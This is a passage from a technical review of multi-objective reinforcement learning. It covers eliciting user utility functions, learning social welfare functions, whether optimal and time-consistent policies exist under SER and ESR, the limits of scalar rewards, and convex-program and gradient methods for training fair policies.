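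Zintgraf and colleagues use the fact that the user wants more of every objective to ask fewer questions. They start from a guess that utility is an equally weighted sum of the objectives, and they add artificial comparisons in which every option beats the worst conceivable outcome and loses to the best. The initial guess helped at first but hurt later, so they removed it after five queries. They choose the next option to show by expected improvement, which favours options that might turn out better than the best one so far.

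One study compared four types of query. In a pairwise query, the user compares the current favourite with a new option. In a ranking query, the user inserts the new option into an ordered list. In a clustering query, the user picks a best option and groups options that are roughly equal. The fourth type combines ranking with clustering.

Over 100 runs with simulated users and five objectives, pairwise queries did worst on average, especially when the answers were noisy, and ranking queries generally did best. But a ranking query gives the algorithm more comparisons than a pairwise one, so comparing methods by the number of queries favours ranking. The simulated utilities were also sums of one curve per objective, so the simulations didn't test preferences such as the minimum, in which the value of one objective depends on another.

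The advantage largely disappeared with real people. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose between job offers that differed in salary, probation time and days of working from home. They had one minute for each query type, enough to answer about 15 pairwise queries or 8 to 10 of another type. All query types led to jobs of similar utility. Most participants preferred ranking, although more of them felt the algorithm understood them when it used pairwise queries.

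Zintgraf and colleagues asked these participants to act out a persona whose preferences were described to them. This let the researchers measure errors, but it tested whether people can apply a given preference rather than whether the method finds their own. *CRED* (2026) has the same limitation because its instructions defined the correct reward. Its 25 participants, recruited on a university campus, chose between pairs of robot trajectories in six queries per task. They found the queries that CRED selected easier to evaluate than the alternatives. Some outliers may have come from people who ignored the instructions.

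In the Amsterdam study, two municipal experts used their own preferences to choose among 75 traffic-light settings, which remained after Zintgraf and colleagues removed the dominated ones from 256 simulated settings. The experts stopped after 22 and 20 pairwise queries, and after 8 and 12 ranking queries. They arrived at the same setting with ranking but at different ones with pairwise queries, and both preferred ranking. This is encouraging evidence that experts can use such a tool with eleven objectives, but with only two people and no known correct answer, we can't tell whether they found the best setting.

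The heart transplant study better indicates accuracy on people's own preferences, although it fits only a weighted sum. After the elicitation, each participant answered ten further random queries, and the learned weights matched 75.8% of the answers on average. This figure probably understates the fit, because an answer of "too close to call" counts as a match only when the weighted sum rates the options exactly equal, which seldom happens. The average also excludes everyone who gave up.

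Elicitation can happen while the agent is still learning about its environment. Hayes and colleagues describe one algorithm for weighted sums and another, Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling, for any continuous utility function. Both select questions based on the uncertainty in their estimates of the user's utility.

When a Gaussian process is fitted to comparisons of average outcomes, the distances between the utilities it assigns come from the assumption that people make fewer mistakes when the difference in utility is larger. The utilities may therefore look cardinal, but they don't measure how much risk someone would accept, which can't be inferred from how reliably they choose between two certain outcomes. The fitted function is suitable for SER, but a designer using ESR needs to include lotteries among the options.

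### Guarantees that cover only weighted sums

Shao and colleagues prove that on the order of d log(d/ε) comparisons are enough to find a nearly optimal policy when the environment is known and the user's utility is a weighted sum. The term ε is the smallest difference in value the user can notice.

The algorithm first asks the user to compare the policies that are best for each single objective, and uses the preferred one as a benchmark. It then finds other policies whose value vectors point in sufficiently different directions, and measures how good each is relative to the benchmark. To do this, it mixes the better policy of each pair with "doing nothing", which has zero value on every objective.

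Suppose the user's weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The benchmark gives (10, 0), which is worth 6, and another policy gives (0, 10), which is worth 4. Using the benchmark half of the time is worth 3, which is less than 4, and using it three quarters of the time is worth 4.5, which is more. Narrowing the range further leads to two thirds, so the second weight is two thirds of the first. Since the weights sum to 1, they must be 0.6 and 0.4. With more objectives, the algorithm solves a system of linear equations.

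The resulting loss is at most proportional to the cube root of ε, so halving the bound requires the user's perception to be eight times finer. In the basic version, the bound also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A second version avoids this but requires the designer to set a parameter in advance.

Part of this method also works for nonlinear preferences. Under ESR, the mixing probability still measures relative utility if doing nothing has utility zero, because expected utility is linear in probabilities for any u. Under SER, it still does so if u is a power mean, because using a policy two thirds of the time multiplies both its value vector and the power mean by two thirds. The final step fails because each ratio gives the utility of only one option when u is a general nonlinear function, whereas d − 1 ratios determine the utility of every policy when u is a weighted sum.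 For example, a user who cares about the worse of two average outcomes would rate (10, 0), (0, 10) and doing nothing equally, and those ratings would not show that (4, 4) is better.

### Learning a welfare function from decisions

When the objectives are different people's outcomes, the designer may want to infer the welfare function from an official's past decisions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for power means with a weight for each person. Each decision is described by a vector of everyone's utilities, and the official either assigns it a welfare value or only says which of two decisions is better.

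They prove how the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy grows with the number of people, n.

| Information from the official | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare values | Does not grow with n | n log n |
| Comparisons | log n | n log n |

If each comparison is wrong with probability ρ, the number of comparisons required grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². This factor is about 1.6 for an error rate of 10%, 4 for 25% and 25 for 40%.

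These results describe how the number of comparisons grows and are a poor guide to how many questions to ask. For two people with known weights, the paper's bound requires about 1.6 million comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate within ten percentage points of the best power mean's. The bound has to hold for any distribution of examples, so most problems should need far fewer. A designer who can choose the questions, which isn't possible when learning from past decisions, needs fewer still. If p is at most 1, the outcome that is equal for both people and as good as (9, 1) lies between (1, 1) and (5, 5), and ten accurate answers, each halving the range, locate it to within 0.004.

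Fitting is awkward even with enough data, because the error is not a convex function of p and the weights. Pardeshi and colleagues try many values of p and adjust the weights by gradient descent for each one. They tested this on a food charity's allocation problem, using utility functions that earlier researchers had learned from 18 real donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organisations. But they simulated the welfare judgements, using random weights and a true p of 2.72 for welfare values and −1.62 for comparisons. The estimates improved with more data and less noise, and those of p varied more when the algorithm had only comparisons. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a power mean, but it did not test whether officials follow one.

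Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that a misspecified model poses less ethical risk when the family is restricted to power means, since that family follows from reasonable axioms. But the algorithm returns a value of the exponent p for any official, including one who was following a legal minimum or responding to political pressure. A plausible value could then make the wrong explanation seem more credible than it is.

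### Ambiguous, inconsistent and changing answers

Some users decline to choose between two options because each is better on a different objective. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as a separate answer from preferring either option or being indifferent. They use the answers to infer several objectives at once, assuming that each is a linear function of known features of a run.

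Letting people answer "incomparable" makes the model harder to fit. With two or more objectives, the fitting problem is provably nonconvex for any model that behaves sensibly for very large differences. If an algorithm stops at a local optimum, the bound on its error includes a term that more data does not remove and that grows with how often people answer "incomparable".

The answers also don't fully identify the objectives. Even with unlimited data and a fixed scale for conflict, the answers determine two objectives only up to swapping their labels, and with three or more objectives, infinitely many alternatives fit equally well. This is because the probabilities in the model depend only on the sum and spread of the differences between two runs. Differences of (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and spread, so the model predicts the same answers for a run that is better on one objective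 and equal on the rest as for one that is better on two and worse on the third.

Drago and colleagues then show when policies trained on the learned objectives are Pareto optimal for the true ones, but only for policies that maximise a weighted sum. The ambiguity is more serious for a nonlinear u, because replacing three objectives with a different three can completely change their minimum. A designer who already has a reward vector avoids this problem. Even then, "incomparable" is a useful answer, because it shows where the user has not yet settled a trade-off that u must specify.

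Inconsistent answers are harder to interpret, because they may be slips or may mean that the designer has assumed the wrong formula. Zintgraf and colleagues keep contradictory comparisons in the data, and report that removing them made no significant difference. Keeping them is reasonable if they are slips. But suppose the designer assumes a power mean, while the user follows a generalised Gini function with a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off person. The user judges (9, 1) as good as (3.67, 3.67), which implies a power mean with p of about 0.34, and (100, 1) as good as (34, 34), which implies p of about 0.58. The two values of p differ because the designer assumed the wrong formula, even though the user answered consistently.

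Repeating some questions helps to distinguish the two explanations. If a user's answers match their real preference 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two answers to the same question agree 82% of the time. A correct model would then predict about 90% of answers. If users are this consistent but the model predicts only 75% of their answers, more questions of the same kind probably won't help, and the designer should try another formula.

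Preferences can also change for good reasons. Deschamps and colleagues imagine a commuter who normally insists on comfort but learns of an emergency and wants to arrive as fast as possible. Pooling the answers from both situations would produce a utility function that fits neither. If the designer can foresee the emergency, it is better to ask about it separately and let the user tell the car when it applies. For changes that nobody foresaw, Vamplew and colleagues recommend preparing several policies in advance. The user can then switch without waiting for further training, but only to one of those policies.

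## Checking that an optimal policy exists and what kind of policy it is

After choosing a utility function u and a criterion, the designer has to check separately that an optimal policy exists, because the training algorithm will return some policy either way. An ordinary finite MDP needs no such check, because one deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every state. With a nonlinear u, there may be no optimal policy. If there is one, it may have to randomise or depend on the history, and it may no longer seem optimal when the agent re-evaluates it partway through an episode.

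### Continuity is enough under SER

Rodriguez-Soto proves that if u is continuous, then for any given starting state of a finite MOMDP, some stationary policy is optimal under SER, even among policies that use the whole history. This stationary policy may have to randomise.

The proof first shows that memory adds nothing to average outcomes. Take any policy, however complicated, and let d(s, a) be its occupancy measure from the starting state. Now consider a stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability

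d(s, a) / (sum of d(s, b) over all actions b)

This policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same value vector. The attainable value vectors form a polytope. A polytope is bounded and includes its boundary, so a continuous function reaches a maximum on it. Any policy that produces a maximising vector is optimal.

Rodriguez-Soto states a stronger version of the first step, in which a single stationary policy matches the original policy from every state at once. That version is false in general, but the proof only needs the policies to match from one starting state.

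The optimal policy can also be simple. For problems with long-run average costs and a strictly increasing u, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* shows that some optimal policy is a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives.

Mertens and colleagues write that the state must include the accrued reward under SER as well as ESR. Under SER this is unnecessary if the agent may randomise, but it can help an agent that may not. Suppose there is a single state, the discount factor is 0.5, and at every step the agent chooses between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A deterministic stationary agent gets a return of (2, 0) or (0, 2). A deterministic agent with memory can take the first action once and the second from then on, which gives (1, 1). An agent that flips a fair coin at every step also gets (1, 1) on average,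 without memory.

### A best score that no policy reaches

A utility function that always rewards more of each objective may still have no optimal policy. Rodriguez-Soto's counterexample is

u(x, y) = x/2 + y, plus 1 if x > 0

The agent chooses once between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it chooses (1, 0) with probability p, its average outcome is (p, 1 − p).

| Probability of the first action | Average outcome | Utility |
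|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.95 |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.99) | 1.995 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |

For any positive p the utility is 2 − p/2, so halving p always raises it, but at p = 0 the bonus disappears. The utility can get arbitrarily close to 2 but never reaches it, so no policy is optimal. Computing the Pareto front does not help, because all of these policies are on it. When u is strictly increasing, any optimal policy is on the front, but there may not be one.

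*An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) used the utility 1/|x − y|, set to 0 when x = y. In the same problem, this utility grows without limit as p approaches one half, then drops to 0 at one half. This earlier counterexample is weaker than the newer one, whose function is increasing everywhere, because its function is increasing only in the trivial sense that no attainable outcome dominates another.

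The formula in the table is presumably meant to express that the user wants at least some of the first objective. An agent trained on it would give that objective less and less, and the final amount would depend on when training stopped. Setting a minimum amount fixes this. If the bonus applies only when x is at least 0.1, the optimum is p = 0.1, with a utility of 1.95.

In general, a maximum still exists despite a jump in u if u takes the higher value at the jump itself. A bonus for "at least 4" is therefore safe, while a bonus for "more than 4" may leave the agent without an optimum. The problem also goes away if the user accepts only deterministic stationary policies, because there are finitely many of them and so one is always best. In the example, that would be the first action, with a utility of 1.5.

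### Optimal at the start but not later

So far, "optimal" has meant optimal from the starting state. Rodriguez-Soto also asks whether one policy can be optimal from every state, and shows that continuity does not guarantee this. In the example, the agent first collects (1, 0) and moves to a middle state. There it chooses between option A, worth (2, 20), and option B, worth (3, 1), and the episode ends. Nothing is discounted, and the utility is

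u(x, y) = √(x² + 1) + y/20

| Option | Total from the start | Utility | Total from the middle state | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 20) | 4.16 | (2, 20) | 3.24 |
| B | (4, 1) | 4.17 | (3, 1) | 3.21 |

B is optimal from the start, but A is optimal one step later. Randomising does not help, because u is convex and so every mixture scores less than the better option. The switch doesn't come from a jump in u, which is smooth and strictly increasing.

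The differences in the table are tiny, but they can be much larger with a Chebyshev utility. Rodriguez-Soto uses one with reference point (3.5, 20) and weights of 1 and 1/19 to show that no deterministic policy is optimal from both states. If the agent may randomise, its best plan from the start is to take A with probability 3/4, which gives a utility of −0.25. From the middle state, the best probability is 1/4, so an agent that replans there, looking only at the rewards still to come, will switch to it and lower the utility of its whole run to −0.75.

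Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) rules it out with an axiom called dynamic consistency, and derives a reward function and a discount function from that axiom and the axioms of expected utility.

Rodriguez-Soto calls policies like these contradictory. He warns that current algorithms never reveal the conflict because they optimise only from the start, and suggests that a designer who discovers it might want a different utility function. That suggestion seems premature here. The ranking flips only because the evaluation in the middle state leaves out the (1, 0) that the agent has already collected. If the agent adds it back, it compares (3, 20) with (4, 1), as it did at the start, and has no reason to change its choice.

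An agent with a memory can also act optimally from both starting states, by choosing A when an episode begins in the middle state and B when it has arrived there from the first state. Rodriguez-Soto's claim that no policy is optimal from both states therefore holds only for policies that ignore how the agent reached the middle state.

In a random environment, counting past rewards is not enough under SER. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent left, where it collects (10, 0), or right, where it collects (0, 10). It can then add (1, 1) or (4, 0) on the left, and (1, 1) or (0, 4) on the right. The user cares about the lower of the average totals for the two objectives. The best plan is to add (4, 0) on the left and (0, 4) on the right, which gives an average total of (7, 7).

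But an agent that has gone left and counts the 10 it has already received compares (11, 1) with (14, 0), and switches to (1, 1). If it does the same on the right, the average falls to (6, 6). The original plan made sense only because gains on one side balanced gains on the other, and after the coin toss the agent considers only the side it is on. Kim and colleagues point out more generally that SER requires optimising the whole policy together instead of evaluating each action separately. An agent trained for SER should therefore keep to its initial plan or take account of what would have happened on the branches it did not visit.

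### Utility functions without this problem

Under SER, Rodriguez-Soto identifies a class of utility functions for which one deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every state. They have the form

u(v) = h(w·v + b)

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and h is strictly increasing. A policy that is optimal from the start then remains optimal in every state it visits, so the agent can replan freely.

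However, under SER these functions rank policies the same way a weighted sum does, because an increasing transform doesn't change the rankings. A user who can state a preference in this form under SER could therefore have used a weighted sum instead.

Rodriguez-Soto proves that this form is sufficient and leaves open how much larger the class might be. It can't be much larger if u is continuous and defined for all vectors. If adding the same vector to two outcomes never changes their ranking, a continuous u must rank outcomes as a weighted sum does. For any other continuous u, there are two outcomes whose ranking flips when some earlier reward is added to both. A designer whose preference can't be reproduced by a weighted sum should therefore expect time inconsistency in some environments, and should decide before training whether the agent may replan.

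### Optimal policies under ESR may need memory

Rodriguez-Soto extends the existence result to ESR by claiming that if u is continuous, a stationary policy is optimal from any given state, even compared with policies that use the history. This claim depends on an unproven assumption that for any return a policy can produce, some stationary policy can produce it too. The last step of the proof takes the maximum over stationary policies only, so it doesn't compare them with policies that use the history.

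A calculation that is not in the paper shows that the claim is false. Take the single state from before, with a discount factor of 0.5, rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the utility u(x, y) = xy. The discounted rewards always add up to 2, so every return has the form (X, 2 − X). If a stationary policy takes the first action with probability p at each step, then

- the mean of X is 2p
- the variance of X is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (4/3)p(1 − p)
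- the expected utility is E[X(2 − X)] = 4p(1 − p) − (4/3)p(1 − p) = (8/3)p(1 − p)

This expected utility is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2/3. Taking the first action once and the second ever after always returns (1, 1), which has a utility of 1. No policy can do better, because the utility X(2 − X) is never more than 1. The best stationary policy therefore achieves only two thirds of the attainable utility. Using (x + 1)(y + 1) as the utility function instead, which is strictly increasing even when one objective is zero, adds 3 to both utilities and leaves the difference of 1/3 unchanged.

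This example satisfies the assumption, since a fair coin can produce returns as close to (1, 1) as we like, so it is still a counterexample to the theorem. The assumption concerns which returns are possible, but expected utility also depends on how likely they are, and a fair coin produces exactly (1, 1) with probability zero. No correction or reply seems to have been published yet, though the paper appeared only in July 2026.

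Despite the mistake, an optimal policy still exists when the return is discounted and u is continuous. Discounting means that decisions in the distant future hardly affect the return, and a compactness argument over all history-dependent policies then shows that one of them is optimal. This policy can be deterministic, because the ESR score of a mixture is the average of the scores of the policies in it. But a designer cannot assume that it is stationary, and Rodriguez-Soto himself expects that algorithms for ESR will have to look for non-stationary policies.

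If u has jumps, there may be no optimum under ESR either. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, an agent in a single state chooses repeatedly between (1, 0) and (0, 1000), with a discount factor of 0.1. Its utility is x + y if it gets some of both objectives, and −1/(x + y) otherwise. Taking the first action once, at the first, second or third step, gives utilities of 112.1, 1,011.2 and 1,101.1. Each further delay raises the utility towards a limit of about 1,111.1, but an agent that delays forever gets slightly less than zero. Among stationary policies, only the deterministic ones score below zero, not all of them as Rodriguez-Soto claims. A policy that takes the first action with a small probability at each step approaches the same limit as that probability shrinks. No policy reaches the limit, so his conclusion that there is no optimal policy still holds.

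Time inconsistency is also more common under ESR, where it can arise with a single objective. Suppose an agent receives 10 and must then choose between a certain 19 and an even chance of 30 or 10. Rodriguez-Soto uses an increasing, piecewise linear utility with slope 1 up to 10, slope 19 from 10 to 20 and slope 10 above that. At the start, the gamble has an expected utility of 300 and the certain amount 290. After the first reward, an agent that counts only future rewards values the gamble at 155 and the certain amount at 181. The preference reverses because the gamble's possible totals span the steep part of the curve only when the agent leaves out the first 10.

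If utility is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the objectives, some policy is optimal from every state under SER (the utility of expected returns), but not always under ESR (the expected utility of returns). Under ESR, Rodriguez-Soto can guarantee such a policy only when utility is a weighted sum plus a constant (an affine function). Such a policy also exists for the exponential of a weighted sum if rewards are not discounted, because earlier rewards then multiply the expected utility of every option by the same number, which leaves the ranking of options unchanged.

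### Preferences without a utility function

These results all assume a utility function, but some preferences can't be represented by one. The standard example is the lexicographic order, and Rodriguez-Soto credits the proof to the economist Gérard Debreu. If an agent can mix three actions worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then for each value x between 0 and 1 on the first objective, it can get any value from 1 − x to 1 on the second.

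No utility function can represent the lexicographic order. Such a function would have to give (x, 1) a higher value than (x, 1 − x), so each x would have an interval between those two values. The intervals for different values of x could not overlap, because a larger x outranks any improvement on the second objective. Each interval contains a rational number, so every x would have a different rational number. This is impossible because the rational numbers are countable and the values of x are not.

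The argument needs a continuous range of outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, any complete and transitive ranking has a utility function, since we can number the outcomes from worst to best. With infinitely many, a classical theorem guarantees a continuous utility function if the preference over value vectors is complete, transitive and continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the outcomes never reverse a strict preference. An optimal policy then exists under SER.

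Training an agent doesn't require a utility function that fully represents the preference. Rodriguez-Soto calls a utility function quasi-representative if it has the same optimal policies as the preference, even if it ranks the other policies differently. With the three actions above, the utility function 10x + y selects (1, 1), as the lexicographic order does.

In a finite MOMDP, a weighted sum Mx + y always selects the lexicographic optimum if M is large enough, because the polytope of value vectors has finitely many corners. M must exceed the largest gain in y per unit of x lost when moving from the best corner to any other. For the actions (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), any M above 1 works. For a choice between (10.001, 0) and (10, 1,000,000), M must exceed a billion. The designer therefore needs to know a lot about the environment to choose M, and a very large M may make the second objective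 hard to learn.

Rodriguez-Soto also proves that a quasi-representative utility function exists for any complete and transitive preference that has a best policy from every state. The proof constructs a function that assigns positive numbers to the best outcomes and zero to everything else. This function is of little use for training, because the designer would already need to know the best policies, and an agent would get no signal that it was approaching them.

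The ESR half of the theorem also fails for Diamond's preference for a coin flip over giving the good to either person for certain. Under ESR, at least one of the certain outcomes scores as high as the coin flip, so no utility function can make the coin flip the only optimal policy. The error in the proof is that it scores each distribution of returns separately, although the score of a mixture depends on the scores of its parts.

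### Whether one scalar reward would do

Whether a scalar reward can express the same preference depends on what "express" means. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, and that policy is deterministic and stationary, the designer can give 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. For example, if three actions yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), a reward of 1 for the third and 0 for the others makes an agent choose (4, 4), although no weighted sum of the objectives does.

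Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies as the preference does. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They prove that a scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action can do this only if the preference ranks policies by a weighted sum of their average returns. No such reward can reproduce the rankings given by maximin, lexicographic orders, constraints or counts of satisfied thresholds, except in degenerate cases, such as when one objective is always the lowest.

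In the three-action example, a scalar reward cannot represent maximin preferences. It gives r₁ to the first action and r₂ to the second, so a fair coin flip between them scores (r₁ + r₂)/2. A user who cares about the objective with the worse average outcome ranks the two actions equally, so r₁ = r₂. The coin flip then has the same score as either action, but the user prefers it.

This work does not prove that no utility function can represent a lexicographic order, although Rodriguez-Soto cites it as a general proof of that. Maximin also fails the test, yet it has a utility function. Lacking a scalar reward is a much less serious defect than lacking a utility function, and proving the latter requires Debreu's argument.

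Skalse and Abate prove a related result about risk. If two scalar rewards rank all possible trajectories the same way and γ is at least 0.5, then one's return is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. A designer therefore can't generally find a new reward whose return is the square root or logarithm of the old return. Tree-shaped environments are an exception, because each state can be reached in only one way and so determines the history before it. For the same reason, an ESR utility can become an ordinary reward once the state includes the accrued reward.

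*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a result from Bowling and colleagues that a scalar reward of this kind can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four axioms of expected utility and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. The fifth in effect requires a first step to add a fixed amount to the γ-discounted value of whatever follows. The two criteria fail this condition in different ways. SER with a concave u breaks independence, as in Diamond's example. ESR satisfies independence but usually breaks the fifth axiom, because earlier rewards change how much later ones are worth.

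Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of stationary policies each can produce. They argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise. According to Rodriguez-Soto's summary, they also show that SER can reproduce any ranking of stationary policies that ESR produces, but ESR cannot reproduce every ranking that SER produces.

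The result lets each criterion use its own reward vector, so it does not show that SER is always the safer choice. With one objective for every possible transition, SER's value vector would contain enough information to work out how a stationary policy behaves. But a user's objectives are normally fixed, and SER then cannot distinguish a certain (5, 5) from a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10), whereas ESR can.

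Rodriguez-Soto reports that Subramani and colleagues conjecture the same result for non-stationary policies. The single-state problem contradicts this conjecture. Suppose one agent flips a fair coin at every step, and another flips once and repeats the chosen action forever. At every step, each action has the same probability under both agents, so their SER scores are equal for any rewards on transitions and any discount factor. Their ESR scores with the product are 2/3 and 0, respectively.

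These results bear on a dispute about reward. David Silver and colleagues argued in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its abilities. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, and that relying on one makes unsafe behaviour more likely.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) agrees with the critics of scalar reward but accepts that having several drives does not by itself rule it out. A fixed function can combine the drives into one reward, and the state can include any weights that change with context. The paper's objection is that biological drives act as minimum requirements, which violate the independence axiom.

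The theorems support the critics on specifying preferences, but they do not refute Silver and colleagues, whose claim is about which abilities reward can produce. For many ESR preferences, a designer can also make scalar reward work by adding the missing history to the state. This does not help a user who applies a concave utility to average returns and prefers a coin flip between two policies to either one alone. However much history the state contains, a scalar reward scores a mixture of two policies as the average of their scores, so the mixture can never score higher than both.

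## Training an agent on the utility of average returns

No scalar reward can express a preference for mixing policies, so SER with a concave utility needs its own training methods. In the simplest case, the designer knows the environment's transition probabilities and rewards and can compute the best policy without trial and error.

### Computing the policy from a known model

The designer searches over occupancy measures, the expected discounted action counts d(s, a), instead of policies. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and P(s′|s, a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The problem is then

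maximise u(V₁, …, Vₙ), where Vₖ = Σ d(s, a)·rₖ(s, a), summed over all s and a

subject to d(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s′,

Σ d(s′, a) over all a = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)·d(s, a) over all s and a

The last condition makes visits to s′ equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Each Vₖ is linear in d, so the objective is concave in d when u is concave. Since the constraints are linear, the problem is then a convex program. Every local optimum is a global one, and standard software can solve the program in polynomial time. The agent then takes each action a in state s with probability proportional to d(s, a).

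Any concave function of d gives a convex program, even if the function isn't defined by a few value vectors. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists other cases, including exploration and apprenticeship learning, where an agent imitates an expert.

Suppose the agent chooses once between action A, worth (3, 0), and action B, worth (0, 1). If it chooses A with probability p, its value vector is (3p, 1 − p).

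| Welfare function | Program | Probability of A | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Maximise V₁ + V₂ | 1 | (3, 0) |
| Nash welfare | Maximise log V₁ + log V₂ | 1/2 | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Maximin | Maximise c, with V₁ ≥ c and V₂ ≥ c | 1/4 | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Gini, weight 0.7 on the worse outcome | Maximise c, with 0.7V₁ + 0.3V₂ ≥ c and 0.3V₁ + 0.7V₂ ≥ c | 1 | (3, 0) |
| Gini, weight 0.8 on the worse outcome | The same with 0.8 and 0.2 | 1/4 | (0.75, 0.75) |

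If A were worth (300, 0), the policy that maximizes Nash welfare would still play A half the time, because Nash welfare is scale-invariant. The maximin policy would play it only 0.3% of the time. With the Gini function, the optimum jumps from (3, 0) to equality when the weight on the worse outcome passes 3/4. At exactly 3/4, every p from 1/4 to 1 is optimal. A designer who wants something between (3, 0) and equality therefore can't reliably get it from Gini weights in this problem.

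Maximin and Gini give linear programs. For Gini, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the score is the smallest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to people. Writing one constraint per assignment takes 24 constraints for four people but about 21 trillion for sixteen. A smaller program uses the running totals from Lorenz dominance, since the sum of the k smallest values is the maximum over t of

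kt − Σ max(t − Vᵢ, 0)

With sixteen people, this needs 272 extra variables, one t for each k and one shortfall for each pair of k and i.

### Learning the model while acting

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can estimate them as it acts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2019), the agent counts the transitions it observes, draws a set of probabilities that is plausible given those counts, and solves the convex program for them. It follows the resulting policy until it has visited some state-action pair as many times as it had before the draw, and then it draws again. The paper uses the long-run average reward per step, so d(s, a) becomes the share of time spent taking action a in state s, and the program no longer depends on the starting state.

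Their regret is the expected gap between the best attainable utility and the utility of the agent's average rewards after T steps. For a concave u, they prove that it is at most on the order of

L·K·D·S·A·√(A/T)

ignoring logarithmic factors. K, S and A are the numbers of objectives, states and actions. L is the steepest rate at which u can change. The diameter D is the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization*, continue this work and also analyse regret.

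Quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound, but it starts out very large. With two objectives, ten states, four actions, D = 10 and L = 1, it is 1,600/√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a utility with L = 1 can vary by at most about 1.4, and the bound is uninformative for the first 1.3 million steps. The agent may learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

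L is at most 1 for maximin and Gini. Nash welfare has no finite L, because both the logarithm and the geometric mean become infinitely steep as someone's average approaches zero. The designer can use log(V + 0.01) instead, but L is then about 141 for two people.

Agarwal and Aggarwal tested their methods on a mobile base station that shares capacity among users, with the sum of logarithms as the utility. The methods clearly beat one based on SARSA, a standard value-based algorithm, and came close to an algorithm designed for this problem.

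Cheung (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning with Vectorial Feedback and Complex Objectives*, also gives an algorithm whose regret vanishes, and points out that stationary policies are generally suboptimal for long-run averages. For example, suppose an agent earns (1, 0) for each step it stays in the left room, (0, 1) for each step it stays in the right room, and nothing when it moves between them. Under maximin, the convex program assigns half the time to staying in each room. But the policy computed from that solution never leaves the starting room, so the worse average is 0 instead of 1/2. An agent that leaves either room with probability q > 0 at each step averages (1 − q)/2 on each objective, which is below 1/2. An agent with memory can reach 1/2 by making each stay a little longer than the last.

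Agarwal and Aggarwal avoid the problem by assuming a prior that gives every transition a positive probability. Siddique and colleagues claim that a stationary policy is always optimal for Gini welfare under long-run averages too, but the two rooms are a counterexample.

Approximating the long-run average with a discount factor close to 1 is not always safe either. With γ = 0.99 and a start in the left room, the best policy under maximin leaves with probability 0.01 at each step and never comes back. Both discounted returns are about 49.7, but the long-run average is (0, 1). Siddique and colleagues prove that the loss from discounting is small if γ is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on how long the policies take to settle into their long-run behaviour. In the two rooms, a higher γ makes the best policy settle more slowly, so no γ is close enough. The approximation seems to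 have worked in their traffic-light experiment, where discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99999 gave very similar scores.

### Following the gradient with changing weights

A program with one variable per state and action is impractical for large problems. The usual alternative is to give the policy adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and change them in the direction that raises the utility fastest. By the chain rule, that direction is

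∇u(V) = (∂u/∂V₁)·∇V₁ + … + (∂u/∂Vₙ)·∇Vₙ

At each update, the agent therefore acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the objectives, with the partial derivatives of u at the current value vector as weights. It makes an action more likely if the action's weighted return is above average for that state. The weights change with the value vector.

For the sum of logarithms, the weight on objective k is 1/Vₖ. With the two actions from before, this gives:

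| Probability of A | Value vector | Weights | Weighted reward of A | Weighted reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (2.7, 0.1) | 0.37 and 10 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.67 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.67 and 1.25 | 5 | 1.25 |

The agent moves towards B when it plays A too often and towards A when it plays A too rarely, and it settles on playing each action half the time. At that point the two actions have equal value under the final weights, so retraining with an ordinary algorithm and those weights frozen could produce an agent that plays only A or only B.

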